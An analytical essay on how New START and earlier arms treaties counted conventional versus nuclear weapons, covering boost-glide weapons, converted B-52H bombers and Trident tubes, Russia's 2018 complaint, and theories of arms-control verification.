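Article III counted only two kinds of missile, ICBMs and SLBMs. A ballistic missile by definition follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, which a boost-glide weapon does not. Miller told the Senate that the United States would not consider boost-glide weapons accountable under the treaty, even though they might fly as far as an ICBM and hit the same targets.

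New START had a procedure for weapons that did not fit its definitions. A new ICBM was a "new type" and counted automatically. A long-range weapon that was not an ICBM, an SLBM or a heavy bomber might be a "new kind of strategic offensive arm", and Article V entitled either side to raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled questions about the treaty.

American negotiators told the Russians in advance that the United States would not consider a future non-nuclear weapon of strategic range to be a "new kind" under this article if it fell outside the treaty's other definitions. If Russia disagreed, the United States would have to try to resolve the matter in the commission, but it could deploy the weapon in the meantime. The commission could not impose a decision, so the talks might have continued for as long as the weapon was in service.

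Under the American reading, a conventional glider was exempt because it was conventional, so Russia needed to know what was inside it but would have had no right to inspect a weapon outside the treaty. Article III had avoided this problem for ICBMs by counting them whether they were nuclear or conventional.

An American project to launch a glider on a Peacekeeper booster might have been harder to exempt. New START treated the first stage of a Peacekeeper as a complete missile because the United States stores its ICBMs in stages. The treaty also still listed the Peacekeeper as an existing type because some of its silos remained. The glider and its booster could therefore have counted under the treaty because of the booster alone. The United States could have avoided this by eliminating the old silos, which would have removed the Peacekeeper from the treaty. The Air Force suspended the project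 after its gliders failed in flight tests.

Russia was the first to deploy an intercontinental glider, the Avangard, which entered service in December 2019 and is almost certainly only for nuclear use. It counted under New START without argument in the commission, because Russia launches it on an ICBM that the treaty already covered. Russia acknowledged that it counted and showed it to American inspectors in November 2019. The same glider might not have counted if Russia had launched it on a new booster.

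Each government also tended to read the treaty narrowly when its own weapons were at stake. Russia was developing the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range and a nuclear warhead, and said the two sides would have to amend the treaty to include it. Yet on conventional weapons, Russia seems to have taken the broader view that a "new kind" could be nuclear or non-nuclear. Because both sides argued this way, Article V was unlikely to add a weapon to the count if its owner objected.

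### Counting gliders whatever they carry

Vaddi and Acton (2020) proposed to end this argument in a successor treaty by extending the rule for ballistic missiles to gliders (*A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*). Any ground-launched glider with a range above 5,500 kilometers would count, whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. The two sides could inspect gliders much as they inspected ICBMs. They could estimate a glider's range from its booster's performance and from early-warning satellites, which can probably track it for nearly its whole flight.

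They wanted to count conventional gliders mainly because Russia fears that accurate conventional weapons could destroy its nuclear forces in a crisis, perhaps with American missile defenses intercepting any surviving missiles it launched. Disguise had little to do with it, since Russia would have the same fear even if it knew for certain that the gliders were conventional. Counting both versions limits this threat, whereas exempting verified conventional gliders would not.

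Vaddi and Acton also wanted a stronger version of Article V. A new kind of strategic weapon would count automatically, whether or not it was nuclear, and the commission would negotiate only practical details, such as inspections. To reassure the United States that Russia would not use this rule against ordinary U.S. conventional forces, the parties would attach lists of weapons that did and did not qualify. The exempt list would include non-nuclear cruise missiles and ground-launched gliders with ranges below 5,500 kilometers.

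The plan's weakness is its treatment of sea-based weapons. Vaddi and Acton admit that conventional gliders on ships and submarines should in theory count, as conventional SLBMs did. They excluded these gliders because the vessels had never been open to inspection and checking the missiles on them would be impractical. They suggested a politically binding exchange of information instead, much like the arrangement for the Tomahawk in 1991.

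That exception covers one of the main weapons the United States went on to develop. In 2012 the Pentagon dropped the word "global" from the mission and began to consider intermediate-range gliders launched from the sea. The Navy received $512 million for its program in fiscal 2020, four times what the Bush administration had requested for the conventional Trident in 2007, and asked for $1.4 billion in fiscal 2022. Congress, which had once refused to fund the mission, now pressed the Pentagon to hurry. A treaty like the one proposed would have counted none of these missiles. It might still have been worthwhile, because it would have stopped either side from building an uncounted intercontinental force on land, but Russia would have had to accept that it didn't cover the nearest American gliders.

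### Misreading a missile in flight

A counting rule works in peacetime, when inspectors have days to compare a missile with its declaration. After a launch, the other side has perhaps half an hour to assess the missile. Its satellites can detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust and its radars can track the missile once it comes over the horizon, but neither can show whether the warhead is nuclear. A conventional Trident would have looked the same as a nuclear one and been launched from the same submarine. Its entry in a database as four warheads would not have helped an officer tracking it tell the two apart.

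In *Silver Bullet?*, his 2013 study of prompt strike, James Acton distinguished several versions of this danger. A country might mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (warhead ambiguity). It might think a weapon aimed at another country was aimed at it (destination ambiguity). Or it might correctly see that it was under conventional attack but wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were the target (target ambiguity). Acton thought the American debate had focused too much on warhead ambiguity.

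The distinction matters for gliders, which their supporters had promoted partly as a safer alternative to the conventional Trident. A glider's path looks different from a ballistic missile's. When Acton wrote, no country had a nuclear glider in service, so an observer might reasonably have guessed that a glider was conventional, though the nuclear-armed Avangard has since made that guess less safe. But a glider can turn, so where it will land is harder to predict than with a ballistic missile.

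The risk from a conventional Trident was probably small. The United States would have launched one or two at a time, far fewer than anyone would use to begin a nuclear war against Russia. Russia could have used radar to calculate where a missile would land well before it arrived. American officials could also have telephoned Moscow first, and the two countries already had a system for notifying each other of missile launches.

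But these arguments hold only if the warning reaches the right people and they believe it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that resembled a Trident on Russian radar. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crew, and officers brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase with which he could have ordered a nuclear attack. He did not order one, but relations between Russia and the West were good at the time, which they would not be in a crisis serious enough for the United States to fire a conventional Trident. Prompt strikes are also meant to come as a surprise, so a president might hesitate to announce one to a government that could warn the target.

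The strongest argument for accepting the risk was that the alternative might be worse. If nuclear missiles were the only weapons that could reach a target within the hour, a president would have to use one or let the target go. But this argument justifies only a force for rare emergencies. Opponents of the program pointed out that existing bombers and cruise missiles would do for most other targets, and these did not raise the same question about nuclear weapons.

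### The Oreshnik

Russia had warned the United States against firing conventional ballistic missiles that could be mistaken for nuclear ones, but it later fired similarly ambiguous missiles, without nuclear weapons, at Ukraine. It hit the city of Dnipro in November 2024 with an Oreshnik that had several reentry vehicles, and fired another Oreshnik at the Lviv region in January 2026.

The Oreshnik did not count under New START because it is an intermediate-range missile, with a range below the 5,500 kilometers that would have made it an ICBM. The Pentagon said that Russia had based it on the RS-26, which would have counted as an ICBM because it had once flown slightly farther than 5,500 kilometers in a test. If the Oreshnik had been an ICBM with six reentry vehicles, each deployed missile would have counted as six warheads, even if it carried no nuclear weapons.

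New START's requirement to announce launches also applied only to ICBMs and SLBMs, so the treaty did not require Russia's warning to Washington before the Dnipro attack. Nobody mistook either attack for the start of a nuclear war. That is some evidence that the danger was exaggerated, although Russia was firing single missiles at a country without nuclear weapons, and the United States, the nuclear power most likely to be alarmed, knew about the first one in advance.

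## Bombers and submarines converted to conventional roles under New START

New START counted a ballistic missile whether its warheads were nuclear or conventional, but it let a country stop counting a bomber once the country had removed the bomber's ability to use nuclear weapons. A similar rule applied to the launch tubes on submarines. The United States relied heavily on both kinds of conversion to meet the treaty's limits. In 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm that some of the converted bombers and tubes were incapable of nuclear use, and the two governments were still arguing about this when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023.

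### One warhead per bomber

New START counted each deployed nuclear-equipped bomber as one warhead, whereas START I had counted most American bombers with nuclear cruise missiles as ten. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* described the new rule to the Senate as a compromise, since bombers ordinarily carried no nuclear weapons but crews could load some from stores on or near the base. It added that bombers fly too slowly for a surprise first strike and are therefore considered stabilizing.

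These reasons justify a discount but not its size. Any number between zero and a full load would have been a compromise, and ten had already worked under START I.

When New START expired, the US Air Force had 76 B-52Hs, of which 46 could use nuclear weapons. A B-52H can carry 20 air-launched cruise missiles:

- Under New START, the 46 bombers counted as 46 warheads.
- Under START I's rule, they would have counted as 460.
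- Fully loaded, they could have carried 920.

The treaty therefore left up to 874 cruise missiles out of the count, more than half of the 1,550 warheads that it allowed.

The United States did not keep that many weapons ready for its bombers. Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian version of an annual estimate by the American researcher Hans Kristensen and colleagues, puts about 300 warheads at American bomber bases and about 1,370 on ballistic missiles. The 300 include bombs for the Air Force's roughly 20 B-2s. Even if all 66 or so nuclear-capable bombers had counted as deployed, the treaty would have counted only one weapon for every four to five at the bases.

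Critics objected to the bomber rule in 2010. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* disputed the claim that the treaty would cut deployed warheads by a third. The Moscow Treaty had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200, so a country already at 1,700 had to remove only 150 weapons, and under the bomber rule it might not have to remove any. The arithmetic supports the critics. A country with 66 deployed bombers could have put 1,484 warheads on missiles, kept 300 more at its bomber bases, and had 1,784 weapons ready while declaring 1,550, because each bomber counted as one warhead. In practice the United States stayed well below the ceiling.

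Under this rule, taking 30 bombers out of the count made room for only 30 more warheads, about 2 percent of the allowance. Conversion helped more with the limits of 700 and 800 on missiles, launchers and bombers, because each bomber removed from the count made room for another missile silo or submarine tube.

### How a bomber left the count

Destroying a bomber was the simpler way to remove it. The owner cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. The pieces then lay in the open for 60 days so satellites could photograph them.

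A converted bomber still flies, so Part Three of the treaty's Protocol, which contained the procedures, required more steps:

1. The owner notified the other side that a conversion had begun and described the procedure. The Protocol listed two procedures for bombers, but the owner could also develop its own.
2. The owner altered the aircraft so that it was incapable of employing nuclear weapons, in a way that allowed the other side to confirm the result.
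3. For the first converted bomber of each type, the owner held an exhibition, which also had to demonstrate the conversion procedure.
4. When the owner declared a conversion complete, the bomber went to a viewing site, where it had to stay on the ground, open to inspection, for 30 days.
5. The owner could then use the bomber for any purpose consistent with the treaty, subject to later inspections.

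A government that invented its own procedure had to answer questions about it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission and demonstrate it if asked, though drawings and photographs could be enough. It could continue work while the other side was still asking questions. The negotiators also loosened one of the listed procedures. START I had referred to the "joints" that hold weapons under a bomber's wings, whereas New START referred to "external attachments", so an owner could alter another part of the attachment instead of the joint.

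The word "incapable" was stricter than START I's "not equipped" and closer to what Soviet negotiators had wanted in that treaty, but it left unclear how permanent the incapacity had to be. For example, a bomber missing a vital switch cannot use a nuclear weapon, but it was unclear whether the bomber counted as incapable if a mechanic could put the switch back a week later. The Protocol set no minimum time or cost for reversing a conversion.

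The treaty did provide for a second check on some other launchers. The United States had earlier converted five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold missile defense interceptors. New START exempted these silos in return for two exhibitions, the first to confirm the conversion and the second to confirm that the United States had not reversed it.

#### Both versions at one base

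New START kept START I's ban on basing nuclear and conventional heavy bombers together, but added "unless otherwise agreed". In a statement attached to the treaty, the two governments agreed to allow shared basing for bombers of the same type. American negotiators had told the Russians that they planned to keep both versions of the B-52H at one base.

General James Kowalski, then head of Global Strike Command, which operates the Air Force's bombers and ICBMs, told reporters that he would spread the converted B-52Hs evenly through the force. He did not want a conventional-only squadron because it would disrupt training, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He expected at the time to convert "roughly 28" aircraft.

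Shared bases made it harder to verify that converted bombers were still conventional. START I had kept conventional bombers well away from nuclear weapons, so preparing one for a nuclear mission would have required moving either the bomber or the weapons. Under New START, a converted B-52H could share a base with nuclear-capable B-52Hs, with crews trained on the same aircraft and sometimes with nuclear weapons stored nearby. Inspectors therefore had to rely almost entirely on the features of the aircraft to tell the two types apart.

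### The B-1B

The B-1B entered service in the 1980s as a nuclear bomber. The Air Force gave it a purely conventional role in the 1990s, but it still counted under START I. To remove it from the count, the Air Force welded a metal sleeve into an attachment point for each external pylon that could have held nuclear cruise missiles, so the pylons no longer fitted. It also removed the weapon-bay cable connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons. It finished converting the last aircraft in early 2011, just after New START entered into force.

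Arms treaties usually classified a whole type of bomber by its most dangerous example. New START also used this rule to decide when a type left the treaty. The B-1B stayed under the treaty as long as one nuclear B-1B remained, and each converted aircraft had to be distinguishable from the nuclear ones. When the last one was converted, the whole type, more than 60 aircraft, left the treaty.

Ellsworth and Dyess, the air bases in South Dakota and Texas where the B-1Bs were stationed, no longer had any bombers subject to the treaty, so they dropped off the list of declared facilities. Without a special provision, Russian inspectors would have had no right to go there and check that the aircraft were still conventional. The negotiators had therefore agreed in advance on special inspections of converted B-1Bs at the two bases. The same terms would have applied to any other bomber type that either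 country converted completely.

A fully converted type is easier to police than a mixed one. A single B-1B with nuclear connectors would have been a violation, as a single banned missile would have been under the INF Treaty. With a mixed type, inspectors have to establish which version each aircraft is supposed to be and then check that its features match.

### Four submarines rebuilt for cruise missiles

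The US Navy built 18 Ohio-class submarines, each with 24 tubes for ballistic missiles. In the 2000s it rebuilt the four oldest to carry Tomahawk cruise missiles. On each boat, 22 tubes can hold seven Tomahawks apiece, 154 in all, and the other two tubes became exits for divers. START I kept counting these submarines as if they still carried ballistic missiles. New START did not count them, and an agreed statement provided for exhibitions at which Russian inspectors could confirm that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles.

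The exemption was valuable because the four boats had 96 tubes, equal to 12 percent of the 800 launchers and bombers that New START allowed. Russia did not make these submarines a main part of its later complaint, probably because the conversion was so extensive. The Navy had fitted the tubes with canisters for much smaller missiles, and turning a boat back into a ballistic missile submarine would have required another long stay in a shipyard.

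The converted submarines could carry a total of up to 616 cruise missiles, which no treaty limited. New START's conversion rule required only that their tubes be unable to launch ballistic missiles. The United States was retiring its nuclear Tomahawks by its own choice at about the time the treaty took effect, so the submarines carried conventional ones, but the exemption did not require this.

### What the Air Force changed on the B-52H

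The Air Force began converting B-52Hs in 2015 and finished early in 2017. A letter that Russia sent to the United States in 2018, which the Wall Street Journal later published, lists the changes. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, which quotes the letter, the Air Force did four things to each aircraft:

- It removed the nuclear code enabling switch, part of the system through which a crew unlocks its nuclear weapons, and an interconnection box.
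- It mounted a plate that blocks the switch from going back in.
- It removed certain cable connectors.
- It put caps on certain bundles of wire.

The Air Force left the capped wires in the B-52H. It also left the attachments under the wings usable, because the bomber's nuclear and conventional cruise missiles used the same pylons, and blocking them would have removed one of its main conventional weapons. The Air Force had welded the attachments shut on the B-1B, which did not depend on its cruise-missile pylons. Almost the only B-52H parts that served nuclear weapons alone were a few switches, connectors and wires, which are small and easy to replace.

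The two versions look different from the outside. TWZ notes that a nuclear-capable B-52H now has a prominent antenna on each side of its rear fuselage. Inspectors can use the antennas to identify the aircraft, but can learn little from them about how quickly someone could restore a converted bomber's nuclear capability.

#### How many aircraft

Both TWZ and Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, give 30 converted aircraft in the active fleet. The Air Force also converted B-52Hs in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, and published figures for these range from 10 to 12. The best total is 41, the number Russia used in its complaints, which leaves 11 in storage if 30 are in service. The figures probably differ because of rounding and because aircraft move between the two groups, as when the Air Force returned a B-52H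 from storage to active service in 2021.

The Air Force converted some bombers that were already parked in the desert at Davis-Monthan. Under another of the treaty's agreed statements, an American nuclear bomber waiting there for conversion or elimination still counted as deployed, as though it were at its old base. To stop these aircraft from counting, the Air Force had to either cut them up or convert them, and a converted bomber could still replace one lost in an accident.

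### The disabled Trident tubes

The 14 Ohio-class submarines that still carry ballistic missiles also had 24 tubes each. To stay within New START's limits, the Navy disabled four tubes on each boat. It reportedly removed the gas generator that pushes a missile out of the tube and bolted the tube's cover shut. The Protocol allowed conversion of individual tubes, so the Navy could reduce its count without giving up a whole submarine.

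The number of submarines the Navy converted in this way should be 14, not ten as some accounts say. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a US Navy officer in the Naval Institute's magazine, reports that the 14 boats were built with 336 tubes and that 20 on each still work after conversion. That makes 280 working tubes and 56 disabled ones, and Russia's complaint also gave the figure of 56. Converting only ten boats would have disabled 40 tubes and left 296, but the official American plan for meeting the limit of 800 had room for only 280, alongside 454 ICBM launchers and 66 bombers.

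The tubes were, in principle, straightforward to inspect. After a conversion, the Navy had to make the submarine available at its base for 30 days, and the first conversion also required an exhibition. But as with the B-52H, the four disabled tubes shared a hull with 20 working ones. The crew, fire-control equipment and bases needed to launch a Trident all remained in use.

### Russia's complaint of February 2018

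The Congressional Research Service writes that the United States and Russia both met New START's deadline of February 5, 2018. Russia's Foreign Ministry partly disputed this in a statement that day. It said the United States had reached the limits partly by converting Trident tubes and B-52Hs in a way that did not let Russia confirm that they could no longer launch SLBMs or use nuclear weapons. Russia held that tubes and bombers still counted toward the limits if it could not confirm their conversion.

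The letter of 2018 set out the technical objection, which was that the United States could potentially reverse the changes with little trouble. Russian officials later put the total at 101 items: 56 tubes, 41 bombers, and four missile silos that the United States had relabeled as training silos. (The silos raised a separate question about labels, since nobody had converted them to another role.)

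The United States replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements because the tubes and bombers could not use nuclear weapons in their present condition, and the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

The Protocol required that the other party be able to confirm the result, which supports Russia, but it also let the owner choose the procedure and keep using it during a dispute, which supports the United States. It named no one who could decide whether an inspector's doubts were reasonable, and the commission could not impose a decision on either side.

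The hundred or so items mattered because the United States was already at one of the three limits. The first column of figures below shows what it declared in February 2018. The second shows what the totals would have been if the Air Force had restored the 30 active B-52Hs. The third adds Tridents in all 56 disabled tubes, each with 4.4 warheads, the average for deployed Tridents in 2021.

| | Declared | With 30 more nuclear B-52Hs | With 56 more Tridents as well | Limit |
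|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 652 | 682 | 738 | 700 |
| Warheads, as counted | 1,350 | 1,380 | 1,626 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 830 | 886 | 800 |

Restoring the bombers alone would have broken only the last limit. Under the treaty's counting rules, they would have added just 30 warheads, although 30 B-52Hs can carry 600 cruise missiles. Restoring the tubes could have taken the United States over all three limits if the Navy had enough spare missiles and warheads to fill them. A Russian planner therefore had more reason to worry about the tubes, mainly because of how fast they could let the United States expand its force in a crisis or after the treaty ended. There was no public evidence that the United States had secretly restored any bombers or tubes.

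#### No public settlement

The two governments discussed the problem in the commission but did not announce a technical solution. TWZ writes that it is unclear what further steps, if any, the Air Force took on the B-52H to address Russia's concerns. Despite the dispute, the two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021.

The two sides had suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume on its territory. On February 21, 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. His main reasons concerned the war in Ukraine and American support for Kyiv, but the Foreign Ministry again accused the United States of exceeding the limits by removing about a hundred items from the count. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported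 in March that Russia had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. The complaint about the conversions remained unresolved, and the two sides no longer had a working procedure for settling it.

The conversions probably did not cause the suspension. Russia had tolerated them for five years and had extended the treaty during that time. But they gave Russia a legal argument to use once it wanted to leave for other reasons. A more permanent conversion would have removed that argument, but the United States would have lost equipment it wanted to keep.

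### Reversing the conversions after the treaty

The best evidence that the conversions could be reversed, as Russia had argued, later came from the Air Force. In the summer of 2024, committees in both houses of Congress wanted it to start restoring the converted B-52Hs to nuclear capability within a month of New START's end. The Air Force estimated that this would cost about $4.5 million for about 30 aircraft, or roughly $150,000 each. Albon quotes Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 program office, as telling reporters that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy".

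Although the work was easy, the Air Force did not expect to finish until 2029, at a rate of about ten aircraft a year, because it would do the work when the bombers came in for scheduled maintenance. The maintenance depot usually sets its schedule two years in advance. The Air Force could presumably go faster in an emergency, since the delay came from waiting for scheduled maintenance rather than from the work on each aircraft. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at a think tank linked to the Air Force, thought that the wiring was probably still in place and that mechanics could reinstall the missing parts.

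Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, objected that restoring the bombers would cost "a great deal of money" and interfere with plans to modernize them. The estimate does not support his objection about cost. Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (2026) gives $19 billion for new B-52 engines and $3 billion for new radars. The Air Force requested $30 million for fiscal 2027 just to begin developing a new weapon pylon for the B-52H, more than six times the estimated cost of restoring all 30 aircraft. Smith's concern about the schedule was more reasonable, because the same aircraft have to go through the depots for upgrades. Other opponents worried that preparing to expand the nuclear force would make future negotiations with Russia harder.

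In Section 1626 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2025, Congress ultimately allowed the Air Force to restore the B-52Hs after New START expired but did not require it to.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Soon afterward, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it had the capability and training to make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again "if directed by the President". It said the same about putting several warheads on each Minuteman III, the American ICBM, which now carries one. The command described these as options and declined to comment on how it would use its forces.

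#### Decisions since February 2026

As of early October 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have announced a decision to restore the converted B-52Hs' nuclear capability. That summer, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg claimed in *US readies B-52 for global conflict* that the Pentagon planned to restore nuclear capability to every available B-52. It attributed this to TWZ, but the claim may be the February statement with its condition left out.

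The evidence on the B-1B is no better. Soha's *Khôi phục khả năng mang vũ khí hạt nhân cho B-1B Lancer*, a Vietnamese report from May 2026, cites unnamed media and analysts who believed the Pentagon was considering giving the aircraft a nuclear role again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Plans to Keep B-1s Through 2037, Fly B-2s Longer* reports that the Air Force intends to keep the bomber longer than it had planned, but this is weak evidence of a nuclear mission because B-1Bs have been used heavily in conventional wars, including the recent one against Iran. To restore the nuclear role, the Air Force would also have to undo the welding on the attachment points or mount the missiles elsewhere, and its B-1B crews have not trained for nuclear missions since the 1990s.

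The Air Force may also have little need for the old bombers. The B-21, a new stealth bomber, will carry nuclear weapons, and no treaty now limits how many the United States can buy. The only nuclear weapon the Air Force authorizes for the B-52H is an aging cruise missile, so more nuclear B-52Hs would be of limited use without more missiles. A replacement is in development.

The only report of action on submarines is Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (February 10, 2026), which stated that the Navy had begun putting more "ICBMs" onto some submarines since the treaty expired. Submarines carry SLBMs, not ICBMs, so it is unclear whether the article meant missiles or warheads. Loading more missiles would probably mean that the Navy had started to reopen the disabled tubes, while adding warheads to the missiles already on board would not require reopening any. In October,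 Howard still gave 20 operational tubes per boat, which suggests that the Navy had not reopened them across the fleet, although she may have been repeating the figure from the treaty years.

The disabled tubes will disappear when the Navy retires the submarines. It plans to replace the 14 Ohio-class boats with 12 Columbia-class boats, which have 16 tubes each. The new fleet would have 192 tubes, 88 fewer than the 280 that remained in use under New START.

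## Why the treaties treated similar weapons differently

The INF Treaty made the United States destroy its ground-launched Tomahawks but did not restrict the same missile on ships. New START counted a conventional warhead on a ballistic missile, but the United States held that it did not count a conventional glider that could fly just as far. The treaties may have treated similar weapons differently because negotiators chose limits that each side could verify, or because each government protected the weapons it most wanted to keep.

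### The cases compared

| Case | What counted | Difference the rule relied on | Who could observe it | How fast the owner could reverse it | After the rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II: bombers with cruise missiles | Bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional | Visible features of the bomber | The other side's satellites | A stay in a workshop | START I set new rules |
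| START I: air-launched cruise missiles | Bombers equipped for nuclear missiles; new, distinguishable conventional missiles were exempt | Features that the owner declared and exhibited | Inspectors | Unknown; the US Air Force had swapped warheads in the other direction | New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead |
| INF Treaty | All ground-launched missiles in the range band, with a limit of zero | Range and launcher | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | Nothing to reverse; a violator had to build or hide missiles | The United States tested a conventional missile 16 days later |
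| 1991 declarations on SLCMs | Deployed nuclear missiles, as each owner reported them | The warhead, inside a sealed canister | The owner alone | Hours, for ships in port to load stored missiles | The United States began work on a new nuclear SLCM |
| New START: ballistic missiles | Every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile | None | Inspectors only had to count | Rearming would not have changed the count | No limit has replaced it |
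| New START: gliders, by the American reading | Only gliders on missiles that the treaty already covered | Flight path and conventional warhead | Satellites and radars for the flight, nobody for the warhead | Unknown | No limit has replaced it |
| New START: converted bombers and submarine tubes | Items still able to use nuclear weapons | Removed or blocked parts | Inspectors, until 2020 | For the B-52H, about $150,000 each, at ten aircraft a year | No announced decision to restore the B-52Hs by early October 2026 |

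SALT II, the INF Treaty and New START's rule for ballistic missiles applied regardless of warhead type, so nobody had to find out what a missile contained. The disadvantage for the owner was that its conventional weapons counted as if they were nuclear. The other four rules treated the conventional version more leniently. All but START I's relied on a difference between the two versions that the other side could not see or that the owner could undo fairly easily.

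### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the success or failure of arms control by two properties of the technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It is high if the military and civilian versions look different, are developed and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It is high for aircraft, which have hundreds of uses, and low for uranium enrichment plants, which have one or two.

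Inspectors need to look more closely when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, but if the technology is widely used, a close inspection also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learns how the country could make other kinds of military drones.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
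|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles (ICBMs after 1970) | Intrusive inspection is necessary but tolerable (nuclear materials) |
| **Many uses** | Satellites, spies or restricted inspections are enough (warships, tanks) | "Dead zone": inspection is both necessary and too revealing (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They listed 24 and checked the list against the texts of all arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Five changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they coded the two properties and examined whether states had reached an agreement and what kind of monitoring it used. By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

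American demands for rocket inspections changed as Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, with inspections of both missile sites and space launch sites. American intelligence had reported two years earlier that the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the talks failed. By 1971 the Soviet Union had put its intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. American analysts could now distinguish the two, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

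Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried three times to limit antisatellite weapons and failed. The Soviet Union wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that inspections could disclose too much about other American space systems.

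Vaynman and Volpe left out components and supporting technologies such as semiconductors and satellite navigation. Including them would have made the theory look better, because most would have landed in the dead zone and had no agreements. But they did the coding themselves, knowing the outcomes, and used only two grades, "high" and "low". They also count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support for the theory, although governments may never have wanted to limit trucks.

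A larger difficulty is that the theory concerns military and civilian uses, whereas the treaties had to separate nuclear weapons from conventional ones. Vaynman and Volpe code cruise missiles as easy to distinguish, which is right when they are compared with civilian aircraft. But nuclear and conventional Tomahawks look alike, and the Navy used the missile and its launchers for many missions. That puts the Tomahawk in the dead zone, where the theory correctly predicts that nobody would agree on a binding limit. A conventional Trident would also have been hard to tell from a nuclear one, but it had a single narrow mission and sat at a few bases that inspectors already visited, so the theory predicts that an agreement with inspections was possible.

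It also matters how alike the versions are. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) distinguishes nuclear and conventional systems that only look similar from a single system that can carry either warhead. Experts proposed tags for conventional Tomahawks, but such tags would prove very little on a missile that accepts both warheads.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine the problem of disclosure with a mathematical model. One state could arm in secret, and the other wants to make sure that it does not. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement that relies on outside monitoring can hold if

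[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. The cost of the attempt is k. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

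Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The temptation is then 5, and the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 percent. If the new weapon is more valuable and G rises to 45, the required chance doubles to 75 percent.

If satellites and spies cannot detect cheating reliably enough, the state being monitored has to admit inspectors. But inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war, and if the inspecting state learns enough, it would rather attack or build weapons of its own than keep the agreement. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state abandons the agreement. If the inspecting state needs a 75 percent chance of detecting cheating, but anything above 60 percent would expose the other state to attack, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with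 one.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest historical case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that had hidden the programs. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could see under construction.

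The INF Treaty shows that the most inspection a state will accept can change. After the United States gave up its demand to inspect almost any site, American engineers developed a sensor for the Votkinsk plant that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it.

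Coe and Vaynman selected three very different settings that together account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They found the trade-off in all three, so it is common, but three chosen settings cannot show how often it was the decisive obstacle.

The two studies Vaynman co-wrote explain the 1970s agreements differently. Vaynman and Coe credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart, and that this had little to do with satellites. Both changes probably helped. A government can improve its satellites alone, but only a weapon's owner can make the two versions look different. START I gave owners a reason to do so by exempting new conventional cruise missiles only if inspectors could tell them from nuclear ones.

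### Verification or bargaining interest?

Governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage alongside disarmament and stability, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these purposes at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defense. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical. The institute's view is hard to test, because anyone can say afterward that a weapon a government gave up was not critical. A fairer test is to look at what each government was buying or planning before the agreement.

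#### The SLCM declarations

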